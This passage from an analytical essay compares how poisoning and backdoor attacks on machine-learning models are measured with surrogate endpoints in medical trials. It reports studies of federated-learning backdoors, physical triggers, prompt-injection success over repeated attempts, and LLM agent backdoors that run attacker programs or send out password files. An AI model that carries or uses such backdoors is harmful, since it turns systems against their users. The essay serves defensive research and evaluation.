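As with ASR, these intervals leave out the variation between runs. If accuracy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between one clean run and one attacked run has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times 0.8$, or 1.1 points. This variation alone gives a margin of error of about ±2.2 points, five times the ±0.44 from pairing 10,000 images. With five pairs of runs, the margin falls only to about ±1.4 points, because the researcher also has to estimate the spread from just five differences. Using the same seed for both runs in a pair may narrow the margin if it makes the two runs more alike.

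A poor baseline can also hide a loss. Kaur and colleagues measured their accuracy drops against the five rounds before the attack. If the model was still improving at that early stage, it would have become more accurate without the attack, so the measured drop understates the accuracy lost to the attack. Comparing against a parallel clean run would avoid this.

The margin also has to suit the claim. Kaur and colleagues' 5% limit is about what an operator would notice, and a smaller loss could still be harmful. On their test set of about 380 videos, a 5-point loss means about 19 more mistakes, and the agencies using the system might consider even five more missed crimes unacceptable.

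### Whose cost is it?

Adverse events count against a drug. Chen and colleagues likewise count a model's lost accuracy against an attack, because a visible loss may give the attacker away. But the model's owner suffers that loss, so for the owner it makes the attack more harmful.

The same event can mean different things in different trials, depending on each trial's purpose. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives the example of heart attacks, which measure harm in a trial of painkillers for arthritis and benefit in a trial of aspirin for people at risk of heart disease. Similarly, the meaning of utility cost depends on whose interests the researcher is assessing.

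| Perspective | What lost accuracy means | Effect on the assessment of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Covert attacker | A higher risk of discovery | Less useful |
| Model's owner | Worse service for ordinary users | More damaging |
| Defender | A signal that something is wrong | Easier to detect |

Chen and colleagues count a fall in accuracy as a success for an untargeted attack but as a drawback for a backdoor. If an attack did both, a ten-point drop would make it look stronger as an untargeted attack and weaker as a backdoor.

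Adding lost accuracy to ASR instead of subtracting it can reverse a ranking of attacks. For example, a noisy attack might have an ASR of 80% and lower accuracy by 30 points, while a quiet one has an ASR of 70% and lowers accuracy by 1 point. If one point of accuracy counts as much as one point of ASR, a covert attacker, who subtracts the lost accuracy, scores the noisy attack 50 and the quiet one 69. The model's owner, who adds it, scores them 110 and 71. The weight is arbitrary, but the owner would rank the noisy attack as worse at any weight, because it has both the higher ASR and the larger loss of accuracy. The covert attacker would prefer the noisy attack if a lost point of accuracy counted for less than about a third of a point of ASR.

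A score that penalizes attacks for reducing the model's accuracy therefore ranks them by their usefulness to an attacker who wants to stay hidden. That is reasonable to measure, but it isn't total damage. DBA's accuracy collapse on Purchase100 makes it a poor choice for such an attacker, yet it might be the most damaging result in the benchmark for a company that relied on the model.

Chen and colleagues' rule against scaling up malicious updates rests on the same assumption, since it makes sense only for an attacker who needs to stay hidden. A competitor who wants the system to fail doesn't need to, and neither does an attacker who needs the backdoor to work only once, which is all that Bagdasaryan and colleagues require.

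#### When detection lowers the risk

Chen and colleagues can reasonably reply that an attack operators notice quickly does less harm than its damage per round suggests. Suppose the operator discovers the noisy attack after two rounds and restores a clean model, while the quiet one continues for 300 rounds. If people use the trigger equally often in every round, the quiet backdoor succeeds about 130 times as often in total (0.7 × 300, against 0.8 × 2). The noisy attack's 30-point loss also lasts only two rounds.

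To detect lost accuracy, someone has to measure clean accuracy on data that the attacker cannot influence and that includes the affected classes and clients. This is difficult in federated learning because the server does not see the clients' data. It needs either its own test set, which may not resemble the clients' data, or reports from clients, some of which may be deliberately false.

The loss also has to stand out from normal variation. Suppose accuracy fluctuates around a known level with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the operator investigates whenever it is at least 4 points below that level.

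| True loss of accuracy | Chance of an alarm at each check | Average number of checks until an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 44 |
| 1 point | 6.7% | 15 |
| 5 points | 69% | 1.4 |
| 10 points | 99.9% | 1 |

These figures assume that the checks are independent. The operator would catch a ten-point loss at once, but an alarm caused by a one-point loss would be hard to tell from a false alarm. A five-point loss, Kaur and colleagues' limit for a stealthy attack, would probably trigger an alarm within two checks. An attack's stealth therefore depends on the operator's monitoring as well as the size of the loss. Averaging accuracy over many rounds would expose smaller losses but slow the response. Chen and colleagues advise operators to watch for abnormal swings as well as falls in accuracy, which could help detect attacks that barely change the average.

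Finally, an alarm reduces the damage only if the operator acts on it. Accuracy can also fall because users' behaviour has changed or a batch of clients has dropped out, and an operator who assumes one of these explanations may keep training. An operator who suspects poisoning still needs a saved model from before the attack. Without monitoring, or without a clean copy to restore, the noisy attack in the example could last as long as the quiet one, and the owner would suffer the higher ASR and the 30-point loss throughout.

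## Whether attack success stands in for real harm

Attack success rate and clean accuracy both measure a model's answers on a test set. The harm occurs when the model is used, for example when a car drives past a stop sign or a door opens to a stranger. Medical investigators often face the same gap. They use the term "surrogate endpoint" for a measurement that replaces the outcome that matters and is believed to predict it. For example, a trial may measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumour shrinkage instead of survival. Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper, but a treatment can improve the surrogate and still kill patients.

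### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that these patients have an almost fourfold higher risk of dying from heart complications. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats well. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had tested whether they saved lives.

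The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) did so from 1987. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators recruited people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. They tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the investigators randomly assigned these patients to active treatment or a placebo. Everyone in the randomised comparison had therefore already shown the desired effect on the surrogate.

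In April 1989, the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial because too many patients on the drugs were dying. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports the final count of deaths, over an average follow-up of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
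| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Non-fatal events, such as fainting and further heart attacks, were equally common in both groups, so counting them would not have revealed the danger either.

### What makes a surrogate valid

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict standard. A surrogate has to predict the true outcome, and it has to capture everything the treatment does to that outcome. The second condition means that among patients with the same surrogate history, the death rate does not depend on which treatment they received:

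$$\lambda(t \mid S, x) = \lambda(t \mid S)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the death rate at time $t$, $S$ is the history of the surrogate up to then, and $x$ is the treatment. Extra heartbeats met the first condition but not the second. If the drugs had affected survival only by suppressing them, deaths should not have more than doubled.

For backdoors, the second condition would require two attacks with the same ASR to do the same harm. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) show in *BadDet+* why they may not. They studied object detectors, which find and label each object in a picture and can give one object several labels. An older attack, BadDet, and their new one, BadDet+, both had ASRs of at least 97% on three detectors. But the detectors still reported the true object 45 to 76% of the time under BadDet, compared with 2 to 3% under BadDet+. BadDet might therefore do less harm, since a car whose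 detector reports both a stop sign and a speed limit sign in the same place might well stop.

Prentice also points out that a surrogate is valid only for particular comparisons. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs. By the same reasoning, ASR is more reliable for comparing two defences against the same attack on the same system than for ranking attacks with different triggers.

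#### Testing a surrogate across trials

Prentice's second condition is hard to verify, so statisticians now often look at many trials together. They calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the final outcome in each trial, then check how well the first effect predicts the second. The trial-level $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the effects on the final outcome that the effects on the surrogate explain. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives these examples from cancer research.

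| Surrogate | Final outcome | Trials (patients) | Trial-level $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tumour left at surgery, breast cancer | Event-free survival | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 |
| Disease-free survival, HER2-positive breast cancer | Overall survival | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 |
| Progression-free survival, advanced bowel cancer, older analysis | Overall survival | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 |
| Progression-free survival, advanced bowel cancer, newer analysis | Overall survival | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 |

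Breast cancer patients with no tumour left at surgery had less than half the rate of later events seen in patients with some tumour remaining. But how much a treatment raised the share of tumour-free patients barely predicted how many later events it would prevent. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures, which creates a correlation whatever the treatment does.

Disease-free survival has been a much better surrogate for overall survival, although the estimate leaves out one outlying trial. It also gives results much sooner, because it takes about six years for 20% of these patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20% to die.

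The bowel cancer figures suggest that a surrogate can lose its value. Buyse and colleagues connect the decline to the growing number of effective treatments available after the cancer progresses. A link between ASR and harm could weaken in the same way if operators began checking important decisions by other means.

### Four reasons why surrogates fail

Fleming and DeMets describe four ways in which a surrogate can mislead. Each has a plausible counterpart in poisoning.

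| Problem with the surrogate | Counterpart in poisoning |
|---|---|
| It accompanies the outcome but does not cause it | The trigger works in test files, but nobody can present it to the real system |
| The outcome has several causes, and the treatment affects only the one that the surrogate measures | A defence removes the backdoor, but the attacker can fool the model without one |
| The treatment affects the outcome by a route that the surrogate misses | An untargeted attack causes errors without any trigger |
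| The treatment has other, unintended effects | The attack or the defence lowers clean accuracy |

They consider unintended effects the most important. In 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, cholesterol fell by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total deaths rose by 1%.

Even a surrogate without these problems can exaggerate a benefit if the treatment changes it too little or too briefly to affect the outcome. A one-round spike in ASR may likewise be too brief to cause harm.

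### From a 95% ASR to a 6% chance of harm

A backdoor hurts someone only if several things happen besides the model giving the wrong answer. Suppose a company uses face recognition to open a door, and an attacker has poisoned the model so that it recognises anyone in a certain pair of glasses as an employee. In the table, the 95% is the attack's ASR, and the other probabilities are invented. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened.

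| Step | Probability | Chance of a break-in if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases the poisoned model | 80% | 7.7% |
| The attacker can reach the camera wearing the glasses | 50% | 12.3% |
| The trigger survives the camera and preprocessing | 60% | 10.3% |
| The model gives the attacker's answer (ASR) | 95% | 6.5% |
| The door opens on the strength of that answer | 90% | 6.8% |
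| No guard or second check stops the intruder | 30% | 20.5% |

The chance of a successful break-in is the product of the six probabilities:

$$0.8\times 0.5\times 0.6\times 0.95\times 0.9\times 0.3 \approx 6.2\%$$

The guard matters most here, since the risk would more than triple without one. Halving ASR would halve the risk, but improving an attack that already succeeds 95% of the time adds very little danger, because even a perfect ASR would raise the risk only from 6.2% to 6.5%.

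The result changes if the attacker can try again. Suppose the attacker gets 20 independent attempts and a failed one has no consequences. Whether the company releases the model and whether the attacker has access to the door are still settled only once, so the risk cannot exceed 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. A defence that cut ASR from 95% to 50% would lower the risk only from 39% to 33%.

### Triggers in front of a camera

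Experiments suggest how weak the steps after the trigger can be. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor triggered by a small square in the corner of an image. When they moved the square by two or three pixels, ASR fell from 100% to below 50%. Shrinking each image slightly and padding the edges at random reduced the ASR of three attacks to between 1.5% and 4.8%, and lowered clean accuracy by about 3 to 4 points.

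However, the attacker can prepare for this defence. When Li and colleagues applied similar random changes to the poisoned training images, ASR under the defence rose to between 91% and 100%. In a small test with photographs of printed images, one attack worked only in its improved version.

Ordinary objects can also be reliable triggers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven objects as triggers for face recognition, using 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. All seven except earrings gave an ASR above 90%. The 60% for the camera in the door example could therefore be much too low for an attacker who chooses the trigger well.

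### Stop signs and the cars that read them

Self-driving research has the clearest evidence on what happens after a model gives its answer. Most of it concerns evasion attacks, which alter a trained model's inputs without interfering with its training. These results cannot show how often backdoors would fail in a car, but a backdoor with a physical trigger has to get through the same steps to cause harm.

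Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested stickers designed to hide stop signs from a car. The most effective had an average success rate of 71.2% against the detector alone. In simulated drives with the full system, none of the attacks made the car run the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The car detected the sign before it had to brake and tracked it from then on. With only ten drives at each speed, the car's true failure rate under any one attack could still be as high as about 10%.

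The 71.2% also greatly overstates the attack's effect. It is the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, averaged over nine distance ranges up to 45 metres. Published detection rates for the same detector without any attack imply an average miss rate of 66.4%, because it could not detect the sign beyond 20 metres, so the attack added only about five percentage points. Part of the apparent gap between attack success and harm therefore arises because the 71.2% was not compared with a no-attack control.

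Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the distances at which the car decides to brake, and violations rose by around 70%. The earlier attacks had therefore caused no violations because they were badly aimed, so their failure was not evidence that the car was safe.

Tests on commercial cars gave similar results. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tried published attacks on four car models. Only 2 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car worked (6.7%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. But some attacks worked every time against one particular function.

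They suspect that the cars' memory explains much of the difference. Once these systems detect a sign, they remember it until the car has passed. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed every time the system looks, while one who wants to fake a sign needs to succeed only once. If the system looks ten times and the results are independent, a 95% success rate per look hides the sign on about 60% of drives ($0.95^{10}$), while a rate of only 10% produces a fake sign on about 65% ($1-0.9^{10}$). The success rate per look can therefore greatly overstate the danger of hidden signs and understate the danger of fake ones.

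Drivers can also fail to correct an error in time. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an experiment by Sato and co-authors in which patches on the road made an automated steering system leave its lane before a driver could react. But few studies test whole systems. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review of attacks and defences, reports that 74.6% of the works it covered tested only the AI component.

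### What validation would need

To validate ASR as a surrogate for harm, researchers would need to compare systems with and without an attack or defence, and measure the change in both ASR and harm in each comparison. They could then test whether changes in ASR predict changes in harm, as Buyse and colleagues do for surrogate endpoints in cancer trials. It would be unethical to poison a system that the public relies on, so the data on harm would have to come from staged tests or real incidents.

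Poisoning happens outside the laboratory. In 2018, Elie Bursztein of Google described at least four large-scale attempts within a few months to corrupt Gmail's spam filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day after users got it to post abuse. Tay also repeated messages on request, so it is unclear how much it had learned from users. Neither case involved a hidden trigger or had a reported ASR, so they can't show whether a higher ASR leads to more harm.

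A useful incident record would include the number of times the attacker used the trigger, what happened each time, and a copy of the model so that researchers could measure its ASR. It would also have to include attacks that failed. Covert backdoors would probably still be missing, because a victim may see only an unexplained error.

Until such data are available, researchers can at least be open about the gap. Medicine has had rules for this since 2024, when Manyara, Davies and colleagues published *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, an 11-item extension of the CONSORT checklist. Under the extension, investigators should state in the abstract that their primary endpoint is a surrogate and name the outcome it replaces. They should also explain why they used it, cite evidence that it is valid for this treatment and these patients or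 say there is none, and discuss whether the trial was large and long enough to detect harms.

One of the model answers concerns blood pressure, which has strong support as a surrogate. In 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, larger reductions in systolic pressure went with proportionally larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. Manyara and colleagues note that this evidence comes from drugs and may not apply to renal denervation, a procedure on the nerves of the kidneys. By contrast, in an older sample of 109 trials with a surrogate as the primary outcome, only 37 reports discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

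A poisoning paper could meet most of these requirements in a few sentences by naming the harm of concern and the untested steps between the ASR and that harm.

### Capability and frequency

One view is that ASR measures what an attacker could do, so its failure to predict how often anyone will do it is not a flaw. Similarly, a lock that a skilled person can open in ten seconds is a bad lock, even on a street that has never had a burglary. Past incidents may also be a poor guide to future attacks, since attackers choose when to strike.

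This is a good defence of ASR as a measure of capability, and it fits Bagdasaryan and colleagues' standard of a single successful round. But it covers only the capability the researchers tested. If they added the trigger to image files, they have shown only that the backdoor works on image files. The defence also does not support claims about practical risk, such as Chen and colleagues' claim that idealised tests overstate it.

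Their tail-mean ASR does not close this gap. In CAST, recording patients' heartbeats for longer would have given a better estimate of how well the drugs suppressed the extra beats, but would not have revealed the deaths. In the door example, if the ASR is known only to be between 70% and 90%, the risk from a single attempt is between 4.5% and 5.8%. If averaging over more rounds shows that the ASR is exactly 80%, but the chance that nobody stops the intruder could be anything from 10% to 60%, the risk is between 1.7% and 10.4%. Watching the guard for a week would therefore improve the risk estimate more than measuring ASR for another 200 rounds.

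## How attacks differ from treatments: release, timing and adaptation

The medical argument against final-round ASR assumes that a measurement at a single time can mislead about how long an effect lasts, and that a lasting effect is what matters. If both premises are true, researchers should judge a backdoor by how long it survives and give the last round no special attention.

The first premise holds for backdoors as well as for drugs. Dao and colleagues measured almost the same ASR at the end of the attack under plain averaging and under the median rule, yet the backdoor then lasted 263 rounds under one rule and six under the other. The second premise is weaker for backdoors. It holds for hepatitis because a patient has only one body, so a virus that returns three months after treatment does harm from then on. A federated model goes through hundreds of versions, most of which may never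 reach a user. Whether a backdoor needs to last depends on which versions people use and what the attacker wants to do with them.

### Which version people use

If an operator trains a model for 500 rounds and then ships it in a product, customers run only the model from round 500. Whether a backdoor succeeds depends on whether it works in that model, regardless of how many earlier rounds it worked in. Final-round ASR is therefore the right quantity to measure in this case, and the tail mean that Chen and colleagues propose is at best a way of estimating it. The released model keeps its final-round ASR until the operator replaces it.

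To predict such a release, a researcher needs the final-round ASR of many runs, and the spread matters as well as the mean. For example, one attack might always end at 60%, while another ends at 100% in six runs out of ten and at 0% in the other four. Both average 60%, so an attacker with a single attempt would do equally well with either. With five independent attempts on the released model, the steady attack succeeds at least once 99% of the time ($1-0.4^5$), but the erratic one still succeeds only 60% of the time, because in the other 40% the model has no backdoor and every attempt fails.

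Phones that download every new version are a different case. If people present the trigger $n_t$ times while version $t$ is in use, the expected number of successes is

$$\sum_t n_t A_t$$

If the backdoor is used at a steady rate, the expected number of successful attacks is proportional to the mean ASR over the whole period of use, including the rounds in which the attackers are still active, so the last round counts no more than any other. If the backdoor is useful only above some level of reliability, the share of rounds above that level is a better measure. If one success is enough, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume, the peak ASR matters most.

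Many operators would probably release a new version less often than every round. Suppose they release one every 50 rounds, and a backdoor works for six consecutive rounds at a time unrelated to the release dates. The chance that a release falls within those six rounds is 6/50, or 12%. If it does, people use the poisoned version for the next 50 rounds. The average exposure is therefore 0.12 × 50 = 6 rounds, the same as if every version had been released. Releasing less often makes exposure less likely but longer. This helps only if the attacker cannot predict the release date. An attacker who can predict it will poison the model just before the release, and people will then use the poisoned version for 50 rounds even though the backdoor would have lasted only six in training.

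Operators may also save many versions and release the one with the highest clean accuracy. The relevant ASR is then that of the released version, as in this invented example.

| Round | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.1% | 89.4% | 88.7% | 89.0% | 88.5% |
| ASR | 92% | 31% | 88% | 45% | 90% |

Final-round ASR is 90%, the peak is 92% and the mean is 69%, but the operator chooses by accuracy and releases the version from round 97, which has an ASR of 31%. Choosing this way helps here because the backdoor is weakest when accuracy is highest. If poisoning did not affect accuracy, the chosen version would be no safer on average than one picked at random.

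The choice of which version of a model to keep can even favour the attacker. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that poisons the worked reasoning in a language model's training data. Attack success and benchmark scores rose together during training, and attack success levelled off around the third or fourth pass through the data. An operator who kept the version with the best benchmark scores would probably have kept one in which the attack worked well.

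### What the attacker can see

The attacker also decides when to use the backdoor. In federated learning, the attacker can easily watch for a good moment, because the server sends the current model to every client it selects. With 10 malicious clients out of 100, the attacker receives a copy in about two thirds of rounds and can test the trigger on it.

An attacker who needs only one success can wait to strike until the copy of the model shows a high ASR. The peak ASR overstates the attack's typical strength, but it is close to this attacker's real gain if the fluctuation is in the model and not just in the test. With 9,000 test images, chance in the test contributes only about half a percentage point, so most of a large swing comes from the model.

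The attacker still has to act before the server replaces the model. In the earlier example, the attack's ASR in ten successive rounds was 95, 20, 90, 15, 92, 18, 94, 22, 91 and 96%. An attacker who waited for an ASR of at least 90% and attacked one round later would get 20, 15, 18, 22 or 96%, an average of 34%. Attacking in a random round would average 63%. Watching helps only if each version stays in use long enough, or if the attacker can predict the next change in ASR.

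Other attackers put a sticker on a road sign or hide a trigger on a web page without controlling which version of a model will process it. Their expected success rate is the mean ASR across versions, weighted by how much people use each one.

Attackers who need access for weeks need the backdoor to keep working without interruption. An intruder who has to pass a face-recognition door every working day may be caught the first time the backdoor fails. If the days are independent, a success rate of 95% a day gives a 36% chance of getting through 20 days in a row, and a rate of 99% gives an 82% chance. Some studies count all the rounds above a threshold, even if they are scattered, which would overstate how useful the backdoor is to this intruder.

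| What people use | Attacker who can watch and needs one success | Attacker who strikes blind | Attacker who needs weeks of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, released after the last round | Share of runs with a final-round ASR high enough to be worth a strike | Mean final-round ASR over many runs | Share of runs with a final-round ASR above a high threshold |
| Every round's model | Peak ASR during the period of use | Mean ASR during the period of use | Longest unbroken stretch above a high threshold |
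| The version with the best clean accuracy | Share of runs in which the chosen version's ASR is high enough to be worth a strike | Mean ASR of the chosen version over many runs | Share of runs in which the chosen version's ASR is above a high threshold |

If the operator releases the model only once, the watching attacker cannot wait for a better version but can still test the model and abandon the attack if the backdoor does not work. The intruder keeps access until the operator replaces the released model, even if the backdoor would have faded quickly under further training.

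How long a backdoor lasts after the attackers leave matters in fewer cases than the medical comparison suggests. An attacker who still controls clients can renew the backdoor whenever it fades, so its lifespan matters when the attacker loses access to training before needing the backdoor. This can happen, for example, when the operator removes the malicious clients or when the poisoning occurs at an early stage of a longer process.

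### When the attacker can try again

Repeated attempts make a low success rate more dangerous. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If attempts are independent and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Under that assumption, almost any working backdoor would eventually succeed for an attacker who kept trying.

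Tests of prompt injection show a slower rise. Prompt injection hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. It is not poisoning, because it attacks a finished model through its input instead of corrupting its training, but repeated attempts likewise raise the chance of at least one success. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from late 2025, describes a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan that counts successes within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%, respectively.

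| Attempts | Observed | Every target equally hard | 63% of targets give way 7.5% of the time, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

If every target were equally hard and the attempts were independent, at least one of 100 attempts would almost always succeed. The last column instead assumes that some targets are much harder than others, and it fits closely. Other mixtures might fit as well, so the 37% of targets that it treats as unbreakable is only an illustration. But whenever targets differ in difficulty, the overall success rate grows more slowly than the formula predicts from the average, because the easy targets are broken early and later attempts go mostly to the hard ones.

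The same card reports tests with an attacker program that learns from its failures. Against Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, without extended reasoning, the program succeeded 0.7% of the time on the first attempt and 17.5% of the time within 200 attempts. Even without learning, the 200-attempt figure would have been 75% if attempts were independent and targets equally hard. For Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer screen, VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200, where the same calculation gives almost 100%. Newer models resist better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that success within 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

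Another VentureBeat article misapplies these rates by presenting the rise from 4.7% to 63% as a result for coding, where the system card reports far lower figures. The article is more helpful on why the number of attempts matters, explaining that a phishing campaign tries millions of users once each, while a hostile state may try thousands of variations on one target. The single-attempt rate describes the danger from phishing, and the rate within $k$ attempts describes the danger from the hostile state.

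An attacker using a backdoor in an image classifier may gain even less from repetition, because most classifiers give the same answer every time they see the same image. An ASR of 50% can mean that half the images always work and the other half never do. An attacker whose image fails then has to change something, such as the camera angle. Independent attempts are therefore close to the best case for an intruder who needs only one of 20 attempts to work, but close to the worst case for one who has to get in on 20 days in a row. If a classifier accepts 95% of intruders and gives each of them the same answer every day, 95% would get in on all 20 days, compared with 36% if the days were independent.

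Counting the best of many attempts can also make a weak method look strong. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to the chatbot Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak. They drew 50 answers to each request, at a setting that makes answers more random, and for 83% of the requests at least one answer complied. In an earlier study, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but most of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from the number of attempts, so a control needs as many attempts as the attack.

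### Language models and the stage called "final"

Developers train large language models in stages, so "final" ASR may refer to the end of any of them. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, most of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then shows it examples of good answers. Preference training steers it towards answers people prefer or consider safe, and reinforcement learning rewards it for completing tasks. Outsiders can poison the web text most easily, but users normally use the model only after the last stage.

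In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data.

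That rule does not hold for every attack. *Phantom Transfer* hides a liking for a person, country or religion in ordinary-looking answers. Its success in fine-tuning depended on the share of poisoned examples: 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000.

The gibberish test took place at the end of pretraining, so it resembles a response measured on the last day of treatment. Souly and colleagues studied what happens afterwards in Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained to switch from English to German after a trigger. They mixed in the poison in three ways. All three produced an ASR of nearly 100%, which then declined slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining. The ASR for one mixture fell faster than for another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so a shorter follow-up would have reversed their ranking.

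Clean pretraining also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. These false activations soon became rarer, while the ASR for the real trigger fell much more slowly. The backdoor became a little weaker but also harder to discover by accident, and ASR alone would not show the second change.

#### Clean fine-tuning and safety training

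Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning to give Llama-3.1-8B a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, then continued fine-tuning it on clean data. After 100,000 clean examples, ASR was near zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Souly and colleagues also simulated safety training for the language-switching backdoor, using German questions with English answers. This brought Pythia's attack success rate close to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which had received its backdoor during fine-tuning, 100 examples brought the rate below 30%. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not suspect a backdoor may have none like them. They did not test a realistic sequence of later training stages.

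*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) found that a backdoor in smaller models survived post-training. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the name "anthropic", and the planted behaviour was to download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

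ASR was low after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format that agents use. In the largest model, it then reached 92.0% after clean SFT, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Someone who tested only at the end of pretraining would have concluded that the attack had failed. Early measurements were also misleading in the melanoma trial, where tumours grew before they shrank, but in the poisoning attack it was the later, clean training that brought out the effect.

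The unpoisoned control models never produced the malicious command, so there is no background rate to subtract, and poisoning did not noticeably reduce performance on ordinary tasks. But ASR depended strongly on model size and trigger. At the end of training, it was 13.1% in the smallest model and 51.9% in the middle one. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, it was only 10.5% even in the largest.

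These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. Hu and colleagues justify this on the grounds that an agent in use meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. A rate of 92.7% within 32 attempts could mean an average success rate as low as 7.9% per attempt if all prompts are equally vulnerable, or a much higher one if they are not. It therefore cannot be compared with a single-attempt ASR.

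Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report single-attempt results in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor in finished models, as a dishonest supplier might, and then trained the models on clean programming tasks, as an unsuspecting customer would. The trigger was a code comment, and the backdoor made the agent send out a file of passwords. They tested each of 100 triggered inputs once.

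| Parameters | ASR after planting | After clean SFT | After clean reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest nearly unchanged. With 100 inputs, the one-point changes are too small to be meaningful. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but this could also be chance. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the increase would recur. The remaining backdoor can still be dangerous. If each attempt had a 7% chance of success and all inputs were equally vulnerable, an attacker would succeed within 32 attempts 90% of the time. If some inputs were more vulnerable than others, the attacker would succeed less often.

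Several differences could explain why the backdoor grew in one study and shrank in the others. Hu and colleagues used far more poison in their main test, about 100 million tokens compared with roughly 420,000 in the 250 documents. However, when they cut the poison to 0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model's ASR was still above zero. Their poison also mostly worked better when it stated the rule in ordinary prose than when it showed example conversations. Clean SFT may teach an agent how to use tools without contradicting such a rule. The effect of model size is also unclear, since ASR rose steadily with size in their experiments but not in Zhan and colleagues'.

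#### Follow-up by training instead of by time

Hepatitis trials also differ from poisoning attacks in what happens during follow-up. After a patient stops taking interferon, investigators only have to wait, because any surviving virus multiplies by itself. A finished model does not change unless someone trains it further, so until then its backdoor stays as strong as it was at release. More training weakens the backdoor, but it resembles a second drug more than a period without treatment.

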